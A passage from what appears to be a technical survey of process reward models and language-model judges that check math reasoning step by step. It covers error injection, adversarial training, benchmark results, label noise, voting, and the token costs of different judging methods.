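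In one problem about rolling a die, the generator began by miscounting the odd faces. Later it misread the problem's conditions, and towards the end of training it took a plain average of probabilities instead of the weighted average the problem needed. Juneja and colleagues trained the PRM on errors from both earlier and current versions of the generator to keep it from forgetting the easier mistakes. Half of the PRM's training steps were correct steps from the reference solutions.

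Rules determine whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, nouns, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This avoids relying on another language model, but it could mislabel a correct step that uses a different method. For example, if the reference step is "The tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4," the rules might label "The total is 110 percent of $40, or $44" as wrong because its numbers differ, even though it is correct.

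Training two models against each other can also be unstable. Juneja and colleagues added a bonus for varied output and an optimiser designed for games between models. Without these additions, the accuracy of a solver guided by the PRM fell from 85.2 to 78.4 percent.

They report that solvers guided by their adversarial PRM were 3.4 points more accurate on average than solvers guided by the strongest other PRM, ReST-MCTS, which learns from labels produced by a tree search. However, a plain average of the individual scores across the five benchmarks and four solvers gives a smaller gain, about 2.3 points. The advantage was on less familiar problems. On OlympiadBench, the gain was between 3.7 and 6.4 points, depending on the solver. On MATH500, which comes from the same source as the training problems, the adversarial PRM was level with ReST-MCTS or up to 1.8 points behind.

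A larger generator improved the results more than a larger PRM did, perhaps because it wrote a wider range of errors. The PRM's remaining mistakes fit this explanation. It often accepted steps that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was poor at writing such errors, so the PRM had little chance to learn to detect them.

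### Testing other judges

Injected errors can also test a judge that never trained on them. Song and colleagues built PRMBench for this purpose. They took solutions from PRM800K that human annotators had marked as fully correct and had GPT-4o add one of eight kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing conditions and confident false statements. A ninth group of 165 cases tests for false alarms and contains only correct solutions. The average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

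The benchmark's score combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8. Of the 25 models, all from early 2025 or before, the best were o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both at 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 and GPT-4o 66.8.

A single score can hide a large gap between a model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, passed 95.5 percent of correct steps but caught only 21.2 percent of wrong ones. GPT-4o passed 82.9 percent and caught 58.2 percent.

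The scores are low partly because the benchmark counts redundancy and circular reasoning as errors, and these make up nearly a quarter of the cases. Even a true step, such as "The coat cost $50 before the discount", counts as a flaw if it is redundant. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on redundancy, about the same as guessing, and 73.9 on the four categories that test soundness. The soundness score is the relevant one for a designer who cares only about correctness.

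Because the designer chooses the errors, the results can also show which kinds a judge misses. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model checked 50 flawed solutions for each kind of error, five times each. It caught every contradiction all five times, but caught only 42 percent of the missing premises at least once. It tended to miss flaws like the one in the proof that n² + n is even, which left out the odd numbers. Testing the judge only on contradictions would have hidden this weakness. Telling it to look for omissions helped, but also caused more false alarms.

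Solutions with recomputed steps can test whether a judge finds the first error. Chi and Wang gave several models 100 such solutions, each with 7 to 10 steps. The table shows, in percent, how often each model labelled a step correctly and how often it found the first error.

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 33.3 |
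| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1 | 82.5 |

Kimi K2.5 labelled slightly more steps correctly than DeepSeek-V3.2 but found the first error less than a third as often. A designer who needs a model to locate the error should therefore test that ability directly.

A PRM that scores well on injected errors won't necessarily pick good solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions and compared each PRM's accuracy with its PRMBench score. The rank correlation was −0.05, essentially zero, which they take as a sign that PRMs can favour right answers while missing faulty steps. But the accuracies were all within 2.4 points of each other, so the PRMs' order may be mostly chance.

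### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

The main objection to injection is that a model told to make a mistake may not make the mistakes that solvers make. Taxing the original price is a plausible mistake for a solver, but an injector might write "10 percent of $40 is $7", which a competent solver would rarely write. A PRM trained on many such errors could learn to check arithmetic and still miss a tax calculated on the wrong price.

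*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap most clearly, although it tests whether models correct themselves and doesn't test separate judges. Wu and colleagues trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained injected errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

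They then gave each model a solution that stopped just after an error and checked whether it recognised the mistake. Some errors came from the injector, while the natural ones came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The table gives recognition rates in percent.

| Model and task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
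| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

The models had trouble even though the injector could produce nearly all of their natural mistakes. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 injected errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and at least 95 percent of the time, one of them matched the natural error exactly.

Wu and colleagues think natural errors are harder for a model to catch because they depend on the context. A model makes a mistake at a point where it assigns that mistake a high probability, so it is also likely to accept it on rereading. Even when Qwen2.5 recognised a natural multiplication error, it often couldn't correct it. It corrected 99 percent of the injected errors but 40 percent of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same wrong step.

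A separate judge may do better, because it doesn't necessarily find the solver's mistakes plausible. The gap could remain if the judge and solver are closely related, since they may share misconceptions. The models in this study were very small, so its figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a strong judge.

The evidence on judges is less direct. Chi and Wang tested their Llama-based PRM on ProcessBench, which contains natural errors. Its average F1 was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 injected examples and 19.2 after 20,000. Training on injected errors therefore helped the PRM find natural ones, but 19.2 is far below the 56.5 of the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels. That gap may not be due to injection alone, because Chi and Wang trained on logic instead of mathematics and used a different base model.

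Comparing judges tested on both kinds of error is another way to look for a gap. The table lists the ProcessBench F1 scores given earlier alongside the soundness scores from PRMBench.

| Judge | Natural errors (ProcessBench) | Injected errors (PRMBench) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 71.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 45.7 |

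The two columns use different measures, so comparing the order of the models is more informative than subtracting their scores. o1-mini ranks first and Math-Shepherd last on both tests. But GPT-4o is almost 12 points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on natural errors and level with it on injected ones. GPT-4o wrote the injected errors in PRMBench, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) also found that a ranking carried over from injected errors to natural ones. Its researchers developed an error-finding method on deliberately corrupted solutions. When they tested it on natural mistakes by Qwen3-4B, it kept a strong advantage over the baseline, a model that learned the task from examples in its prompt.

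The gap between natural and synthetic errors may also depend on how the designer asks the question. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini which earlier steps a given step relied on, a task related to finding errors. When the model listed all of those steps at once, its F1 was about 78 on solutions with natural errors and 79 on solutions with synthetic ones. When it considered one earlier step at a time, the scores fell to 68 and 55. The model did worse on synthetic errors with the second method, so a test with injected errors can underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it.

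For now, injected errors are more useful for finding a judge's weak points and ranking judges roughly than for predicting how many natural errors a judge will catch.

### Making the training errors more realistic

Adversarial training is one answer to the objection, because it selects errors that are hard for the current judge to detect. The best evidence that this helps with natural errors comes from *SPC*. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a "sneaky generator" that writes wrong steps and a critic that looks for them. The winner of each round got a reward of 1, and the loser got −1.

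During training, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent on ProcessBench and from 71.0 to 75.8 percent on PRM800K. A reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 71.4 percent on PRM800K.

The two models needed to be evenly matched. The first generator was too weak for the critic, and training both at the same pace made the mismatch worse. Chen and colleagues therefore had the improved generator play against the earlier version of the critic, and used those games to train the critic's next version. Juneja and colleagues also tested their adversarial PRM on human labels from part of PRM800K, and it agreed with the annotators more closely than the other PRMs they compared.

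Instead of injecting errors, designers can collect the mistakes a weaker model makes when it tries to solve the problem. The main training data in *VersaPRM* came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which made many mistakes. Across the 14 fields, ordinary majority voting reached 57.2 percent accuracy, and weighted voting with the resulting PRM raised this to 61.2 percent. The best PRM trained only on mathematics reached 58.2 percent.

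These errors are natural, but their positions are no longer known in advance, so the designer again needs a judge to find them. *VersaPRM* reports 70 percent agreement with its judge's labels in a check of solutions the judge had marked as wrong. A weak model's errors may also be too simple. It might often take the wrong percentage of $40, while a stronger solver makes mistakes only in long problems with several taxes and discounts.

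The remaining option is to mix the two kinds of error, which *SPC* did in sequence. Its generator first learned from pairs of correct and incorrect steps in PRM800K, and its critic learned from about 21,800 critiques of PRM800K steps, filtered using the dataset's human labels. Self-play then added the adversarial errors. The paper says its method removes the need for manual step labels, but this is true only of the self-play stage.

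*VersaPRM* also combined natural and injected errors, but the injected ones added little. Unlike *VersaPRM*, *SPC* checked each altered step with continuations and trained the generator to write errors that its critic missed. Either difference could explain its better result, as could the fact that *SPC* covered only mathematics. To find out whether injection helps on a particular task, a designer can train one PRM with the injected errors and one without, then compare them on natural errors that people have labelled.

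## How accurate the judgements are and how their errors add up

Step 3 of the coat solution taxes $50 instead of $40. Suppose two judges each check this step ten times. The first rejects it seven times and passes it three times. Its mistakes are random errors, because its verdict varies when it gets the same question again. The second passes the step all ten times because it only checks that 10 percent of $50 is $5. This is a systematic error, which repeating the question doesn't reveal.

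A designer can estimate random and systematic error by running the judge several times on steps that people have labelled. Split verdicts suggest random error, and unanimous wrong verdicts suggest systematic error. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always writes the most probable next token, only hides random error, because the judge then gives the same verdict every time, and on a doubtful step that verdict may still be wrong.

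### Small error rates in long solutions

Take a judge that raises a false alarm on 2 percent of correct steps. On a correct solution with 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64.

A judge that accepts 98 percent of correct steps would reject almost two thirds of correct 50-step solutions. With 10 steps, it would reject 18 percent. To reject only 5 percent of correct 50-step solutions, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1 percent of correct steps.

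The calculation assumes that a false alarm on one step doesn't make another more likely. But a judge that misreads a definition may flag every step that uses it. The false alarms then fall on fewer solutions, so the judge rejects fewer than 64 percent of the solutions.

Missed errors have the opposite effect when the judge only has to classify the whole solution as right or wrong. If it catches 60 percent of wrong steps and a solution contains three of them, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 percent. Finding the first error is harder, because the judge has to pass every earlier step and then catch the wrong one. If it passes 98 percent of correct steps and catches 80 percent of wrong ones, the chance that it finds a first error at step 10 is 0.98⁹ × 0.8, or 67 percent.

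### What voting can remove

The usual remedy for random error is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is right 80 percent of the time on every step, and each answer is independent of the others. With five votes, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94.

Voting reduces false alarms in the 50-step solution even more. If they are random, the chance that at least three of five votes flag a given correct step is less than 0.01 percent, and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the solution falls from 64 percent to about 0.4 percent.

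But a judge can also be 80 percent accurate because it is always right on four fifths of steps and always wrong on the rest. Taking a majority vote leaves that judge at 80 percent, however many votes it casts. Voting can even lower accuracy on steps that a judge usually gets wrong. If it gets a step right only 35 percent of the time, a majority of five votes is right about 24 percent of the time.

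Majority voting over repeated judgements helped substantially in one experiment and barely in another. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B-Preview's score rose from about 49 with a single critique to 71.5 with a majority vote over eight. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort, label every step at its lowest effort setting. They collected 32 responses for each solution and took majority votes over groups of up to 16, but the votes were hardly better than a single response. Using the highest reasoning effort instead raised the model's Balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

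Pandit and colleagues suggest that step checking is sequential, so a judge gains more from reasoning at length than from making many short attempts. Mistakes shared across the short attempts would also explain the result. If a judge nearly always misses an unproved claim in a short attempt, a vote over 16 such attempts will miss it too.

A panel of different models might make fewer shared mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested this on whole answers, counting how often the verdict on a pair was inconsistent when the order of the two answers was swapped. When all the answers came from one model, a panel of three strong judges was inconsistent on 24.5 percent of pairs, compared with 25.0 percent for its best member. A panel of three weaker judges was inconsistent on 40.0 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for its best member. Debates between copies of one model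 usually made the verdicts less consistent.

Across the thirteen judges in that study, the less consistent ones also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89), though a judge can be consistent without being accurate.

### How judges score on competition proofs

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on Hard2Verify. The table gives the Balanced F1 of some of them on its three tasks.

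| Type | Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary critic | GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Proprietary critic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Proprietary critic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Proprietary critic | GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Large open critic | gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Large open critic | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
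| Large open critic | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Smaller open critic | gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Smaller open critic | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| PRM | UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |

Every critic in the table did best at judging whole solutions and worst at finding first errors, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The critics' ranking also depends on the task. gpt-oss-20B nearly matched gpt-oss-120B on whole solutions but scored 15 points lower on first errors.

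The low scores come mostly from leniency. Pandit and colleagues also give the plain average of the two rates behind Balanced F1, correct steps passed and wrong steps caught. If the average is A and the Balanced F1 is H, the rates are

A ± √(A × (A − H)).

For GPT-4.1, A is 56.2 and H is 24.7, so it passed 98 percent of correct steps and caught 14 percent of wrong ones. The same calculation gives 97 and 44 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and 88 and 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker critics came closer to approving every step.

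Missing justification was a recurring problem. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held for every input after proving it for only one. The human annotator rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, passed it without mentioning the gap.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether the prompt asks it to name the first wrong step or to label every step, in which case a program picks the first one labelled wrong. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1's from 21.3 to 11.9. Pandit and colleagues think the longer task makes a capable judge look at each step more closely, and they advise testing both prompts on the judge being used.

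A judge's accuracy may also depend on whether it wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 93 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85 percent of those in GPT-5's. It caught errors least often in its own solutions, perhaps because the misconceptions that caused them also affected its judgements. But GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may simply have been subtle.

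When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions, the share of steps they labelled correctly was higher on most problems than the share they had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, but it is a weak test. If 60 percent of a solution's steps are right, a judge that approves every step also labels 60 percent of them correctly.

These scores date from October 2025. Gemini 3.1 did much better than GPT-5 in Chi and Wang's test on injected errors, so newer models would probably score higher on Hard2Verify too.

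### A judge that is too strict on some steps

Systematic errors can also make a judge too strict, and they can be worse on some kinds of step than on others. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini label almost 595,000 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound and compared its labels with the human ones. The model labelled about 83 percent of the steps as sound, whereas the human annotators labelled about 91 percent as sound.

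On a test sample of 1,000 steps, the gap was 7.8 percentage points. It was widest on computation steps (14.6 points), then on steps that verify an earlier result (11.9). The judge also became stricter as a solution went on. It passed slightly too many steps in the first fifth, but only 60 percent in the last fifth, where 92 percent were sound. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that this happens because doubts build up over a long text, later steps are more complex, and the judge confuses the soundness of a step with its closeness to the final answer.

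They correct the judge without retraining it, by adding a plain-text description of its bias to the grading prompt and having it grade again. The description covers how much the judge under-rates steps overall, which types it treats most harshly, and its excessive strictness on later steps. On the test sample, the gap fell from 7.8 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0 to 85.7 percent.

The published percentages imply the following counts for the 1,000 steps, of which 84 were unsound.

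| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged as unsound | 162 | 93 |
| Unsound steps caught | 18 | 17 |
| False alarms | 144 | 76 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from withdrawing false alarms. The judge was no better at finding unsound steps and still missed about four fifths of them. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1 to 58.3 percent. A judge that approved all 1,000 steps would have been 91.6 percent accurate, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

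The human labels may partly explain the missed errors. Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted a step as unsound if its PRM800K label was neutral or negative. A neutral step can be correct, so a judge that passes one isn't necessarily mistaken.

For the correction, telling the judge only how far its overall pass rate was off worked about as well as giving it the detailed description. The breakdown by type and position still helps a designer who wants to know where the false alarms occur.

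When Murugaboopathy and colleagues replaced the judge's mistakes with random ones, the correction left accuracy almost unchanged. The correction can also make an accurate pass rate inaccurate. On a balanced set of web-agent actions, it widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.4 to 38.6 points, although accuracy rose from 51 to 61 percent. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore apply the correction only if the original gap is more than 2 points and more than twice its standard error, and they keep the new labels only if the gap shrinks on a fresh set of labelled steps.

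### When a score and a comparison disagree

A judge that scores one candidate above another should also choose that candidate in a direct comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested this on 650 questions with six answers each. On the easy set, the answers came from six models of clearly different ability. On the hard set, one model wrote all six. The judge scored each answer twice, and its verdicts counted as consistent if the answer with the higher average score also won the comparison.

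| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Hard set, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5 | 32.5 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 50.0 |

The figures are percentages of pairs. Choosing between two answers at random would agree with the scores half of the time. Rates as low as 32.5 percent therefore suggest that many pairs had tied scores, as in Yu's spacecraft test, and that ties counted as disagreements. Part of the disagreement may come from a scale too coarse to separate the answers.

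The paper instead attributes this to poor calibration of the judge's scores and argues that a comparison gives the judge a firmer basis for its judgement. These results can't show which format is more accurate, because they measure only whether the two agree. The self-rewarding study doesn't show this either, because its judge compared steps but scored whole solutions.

In the same paper, judges normally explained their choice before giving it. With a prompt that allowed only the verdict, most became less consistent when the answers swapped places. On the hard set, inconsistency rose by 52 percent for Qwen3-30B, while DeepSeek-V3 was at least as consistent as before. A strong judge may not need the written explanation on some tasks, but a designer should check this before removing it to save tokens.

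These results come from whole answers to general questions, and a preferred answer isn't always a correct one, so the exact rates don't carry over to reasoning steps. The hard set resembles a search in that its candidates come from the same model and differ only slightly. Judges had far more trouble with this set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was inconsistent across the two orders on 7 percent of the easy pairs and 25 percent of the hard ones. The result for weaker judges also fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that their 7B judge did much better on single steps with written reasoning.

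In the paper, the judge wrote a single set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers, which cut inconsistency across the two orders by 16 percent. This remedy should be easy to adapt to reasoning steps. The designer can write one set of rules for how to treat carried-forward errors and missing justification, and give it to the judge at every step.

### How label errors reach a trained PRM

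Training a PRM on a judge's labels has an effect similar to voting. If the judge sometimes passes and sometimes rejects steps that compute tax on the original price, the training data contains both labels, and the PRM can learn the more common one. If the judge always passes them, the PRM learns to rate such steps as correct.

Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team trained PRMs on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels, and the PRMs made different mistakes depending on the label source. The table adds the PRMs' results on OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench, to the averages given earlier. The last column is the average accuracy when each PRM picked the best of eight solutions.

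| Labels | OlympiadBench: faulty / correct | ProcessBench average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 12.7 / 41.3 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 24.7 / 97.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 35.7 / 87.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM with judge labels accepted 97 percent of the correct solutions but located only a quarter of the errors. Its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also lenient, accepting 92.6 percent of the correct solutions and locating the error in 38.7 percent of the faulty ones. The PRM with Monte Carlo labels did worse on both correct and faulty solutions. It rejected more than half of the correct ones, perhaps because the completers often failed on hard problems.

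The human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with less than a third as much data. But they came from a different set of solutions, so the quality of the labels may not explain the whole advantage.

The order reversed when the PRMs picked the best of eight solutions, but only 1 point separated them, and majority voting scored 66.2, higher than all three. This test checks only the final answer, so a PRM that correctly rejects a solution with a faulty step loses credit if the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38 percent of such solutions in ProcessBench, compared with 14 percent for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, whose labels came from Monte Carlo estimation.

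How step scores are combined also matters. This comparison multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts the chance of final success at every step, so its last score already reflects the whole solution. Using only the last score worked better for these PRMs, while products and minimums worked better for PRMs trained on judge or human labels.

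*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* measured the errors in Monte Carlo labels by comparing them with human labels on competition problems from PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63 percent. All seven results are well below the 86 percent that Wang and colleagues found on grade-school problems.

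The paper uses a judge to correct some of these labels. In the earlier coat example, step 3 got the hard label "correct" because one of eight continuations recomputed the tax. The judge detects that this continuation revised step 3 and no longer counts it as a success. All eight continuations now count as failures, so step 3 gets the label "wrong". Correcting labels this way raised their accuracy by up to 10 points, and the average ProcessBench F1 of a PRM trained on them rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

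A second stage raised it to 57.4. The PRM scored its own training steps, and where its score differed greatly from the label, the score replaced the label in the next round of training. This can correct isolated labelling mistakes, because the PRM has learned from many similar steps with better labels. It is less likely to correct a mistake repeated throughout the dataset, because the PRM will have learned that mistake too.

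### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues dealt with noise by keeping only the solutions, about 40 percent, on which the judge and Monte Carlo estimation agreed.

Keeping only the solutions on which two methods agree can make the labels more accurate. Suppose each method labels 60 percent of solutions correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly over five wrong positions. If the methods err independently, both are right on 36 percent of solutions, and both pick the same wrong position on 0.4 × 0.4 / 5, or 3.2 percent. The filter would keep 39 percent of the solutions, and 92 percent of the kept labels would be right.

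Monte Carlo estimation and the language model judge can still make the same mistake. Ordinary Monte Carlo estimation passes step 3 of the coat solution, and so does a judge that checks only the arithmetic. If both also pass the remaining steps, the filter keeps the solution and labels it fully correct.

The filtered data were clearly better than the Monte Carlo labels and about as good as the judge's full set of labels. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, in a larger experiment with 3 million samples, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering, possibly because noise had hidden the difference.

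Zhang and colleagues used the same filter for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. That PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, above the 61.2 scored by the much larger judge that labelled its data. A trained PRM can therefore outperform its labeller when a second source screens out some of the labeller's mistakes. The filter may not account for all of the improvement, because the PRM was also trained on about 1.5 million samples.

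A filter that requires agreement on many steps can remove too many long solutions. If two labellers have a 95 percent chance of agreeing on each step, independently of the other steps, they agree on every step of a 5-step solution 77 percent of the time and of a 30-step solution 21 percent of the time. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in data from 14 fields, including law and health. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps, QwQ-32B wrote critiques, and the team kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the labels up to the first error. About 94,000 critiques passed, compared with 172,000 when only the verdict on the final answer had to match.

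The critiques that passed the filter were of noticeably shorter solutions than those in the test set. In fields where this difference was larger, the resulting critic improved less on majority voting, with a correlation of −0.63. Lee and colleagues tried a looser filter and new labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both kept more of the data, but neither brought the solution lengths much closer to those in the test set or improved the results, so it isn't certain that the missing long solutions caused the weak performance.

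### When step labels do worse than one final label

Lee and colleagues also tested whether step labels are worth having. They compared PRMs with outcome reward models, which are trained only on whether the final answer is right and give the whole solution one score. They tested two versions of each type, one that scored directly and one that wrote a critique first.

The direct PRM beat the direct outcome model on mathematics with human step labels, but the two were about equal across the 14 fields with automatic step labels. The best of the four models wrote critiques and was trained on final answers. The model that wrote critiques but was trained on steps fell behind.

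Noise in the labels may be part of the reason. To test this, Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K at random and retrained the models. The direct PRM got much worse as they flipped more labels, while the critic trained on steps was affected less. Because the flips were random, the test doesn't show how either model would perform when trained on labels from a labeller that is consistently too strict on late steps, as GPT-5-mini was.

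Solution length is another likely reason. Lee and colleagues scored a solution with the direct PRM by its lowest step score, so one false alarm could give a correct solution a low score, and longer solutions had more steps where this could happen. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays within a fixed bound. In their tests, both kinds of model got worse at predicting whether the final answer was right as solutions grew longer, but the outcome models declined less.

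Those tests score judgements by whether the final answer is right, which favours outcome models. Suppose a solver taxes the original $50, corrects the mistake two steps later and ends at $44. A PRM that rejects the solution because of step 3 has judged the step correctly but is marked wrong. In ProcessBench, 15.3 percent of solutions reach a right answer despite a wrong step, and the PRMs did especially badly on them by this measure. An outcome model may therefore be better for choosing among finished answers in fields with noisy step labels, but it can't show a solver or an auditor which step went wrong.

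## What each method costs

A judge's cost depends mainly on how many tokens it reads and writes. For a given solution, the number of calls determines how much the judge reads, and the choice between a rating and a critique determines how much it writes.

### Reading the solution once or ten times

A judge that assesses the whole solution in one call reads 1,000 solution tokens. With a separate call for each step, it reads 100 tokens in the first call, 200 in the second and so on, because each call includes the earlier steps:

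100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500.

Each call also repeats the problem and the instructions. If these take up 300 tokens, they add 300 to the single call and a total of 3,000 to the ten calls.

Judging each step in a separate call that includes all the earlier steps makes the model process more solution tokens than judging every step in a single call. For a solution with n steps of equal length, it processes (n + 1)/2 times as many, which is 5.5 times as many for 10 steps and 25.5 times for 50.

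Caching removes much of this cost. Many providers store the model's processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts with the same text. Of the 5,500 tokens, 4,500 repeat text from an earlier call. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the ten calls cost as much as 1,450 uncached tokens. The question about the step has to come last in the prompt, because the cache only covers text before the first change.

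### Writing a rating or a critique

Tokens a model writes cost four to five times as much as tokens it reads, based on the July 2026 prices that *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b costs $0.15 and $0.62.

Rating ten steps without explanations takes about 10 written tokens, which cost as much as reading 50. Critiquing the same steps at 300 tokens each takes 3,000 written tokens, which cost as much as reading 15,000. That is far more than reading the solution costs, even with ten separate calls.

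Critiques vary widely in length. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to add a short critique after each of its own steps. On AIME 2024 problems, it wrote 2,638 tokens of critique for 6,016 tokens of reasoning. At that rate, the critique of the ten-step solution would be 440 tokens long. When Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.6 check competition proofs, which average about nine steps, it wrote about 14,500 tokens per solution.

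Xu and colleagues calculate that their model, which has a built-in critique, needs 28 percent less computation than the same solver followed by a separate process reward model (PRM) of equal size. This calculation weights read and written tokens equally. If a written token cost five times as much as a read one, the critique would cost as much as reading 13,190 tokens, while the PRM would read only 6,016. The built-in critique would then be more expensive, though it would still avoid keeping a second model in memory.

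### The four methods compared

The table applies these assumptions to all four methods. The last column gives each method's total in read tokens, counting each written token as five. This total leaves out caching, the problem and the instructions.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, one call | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,050 |
| Rating, one call per step | 10 | 5,500 | 10 | 5,550 |
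| Critique, one call | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| Critique, one call per step | 10 | 5,500 | 3,000 | 20,500 |
| Comparison of six candidates per step | 150 | 97,500 | 150 | 98,250 |
| The same in both orders | 300 | 195,000 | 300 | 196,500 |
| The same in both orders, with explanations | 300 | 195,000 | 90,000 | 645,000 |
| Injection of one error | 3 | 3,100 | 3,400 | 20,100 |

At Opus 4.6's prices, a single-call rating costs about half a cent, a critique of each step costs 10 cents, and the most expensive form of comparison costs $3.23. With gpt-oss-120b, that comparison costs about 9 cents.

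Pairwise comparison takes a lot of compute because six candidates form 15 pairs at every step, or 30 if each pair is judged in both orders. The solver also has to write the candidates, which takes 6,000 tokens instead of 1,000.

The comparison rows cover more work than the rating rows because the judge assesses six candidates at each step instead of one. Rating all six separately would take 60 calls and cost 33,300, about a third as much as comparing each pair once. Caching narrows this gap because comparisons at the same step share the earlier steps. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, comparing each pair once would cost about 38,000.

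A designer can also skip some comparisons by running a knockout tournament, which finds the best of six candidates in five comparisons. Finding both the best and the worst, as the self-rewarding method does, takes seven: three to split the candidates into winners and losers, two among the winners and two among the losers. But one mistaken verdict can eliminate the best candidate, and a knockout won't reveal a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

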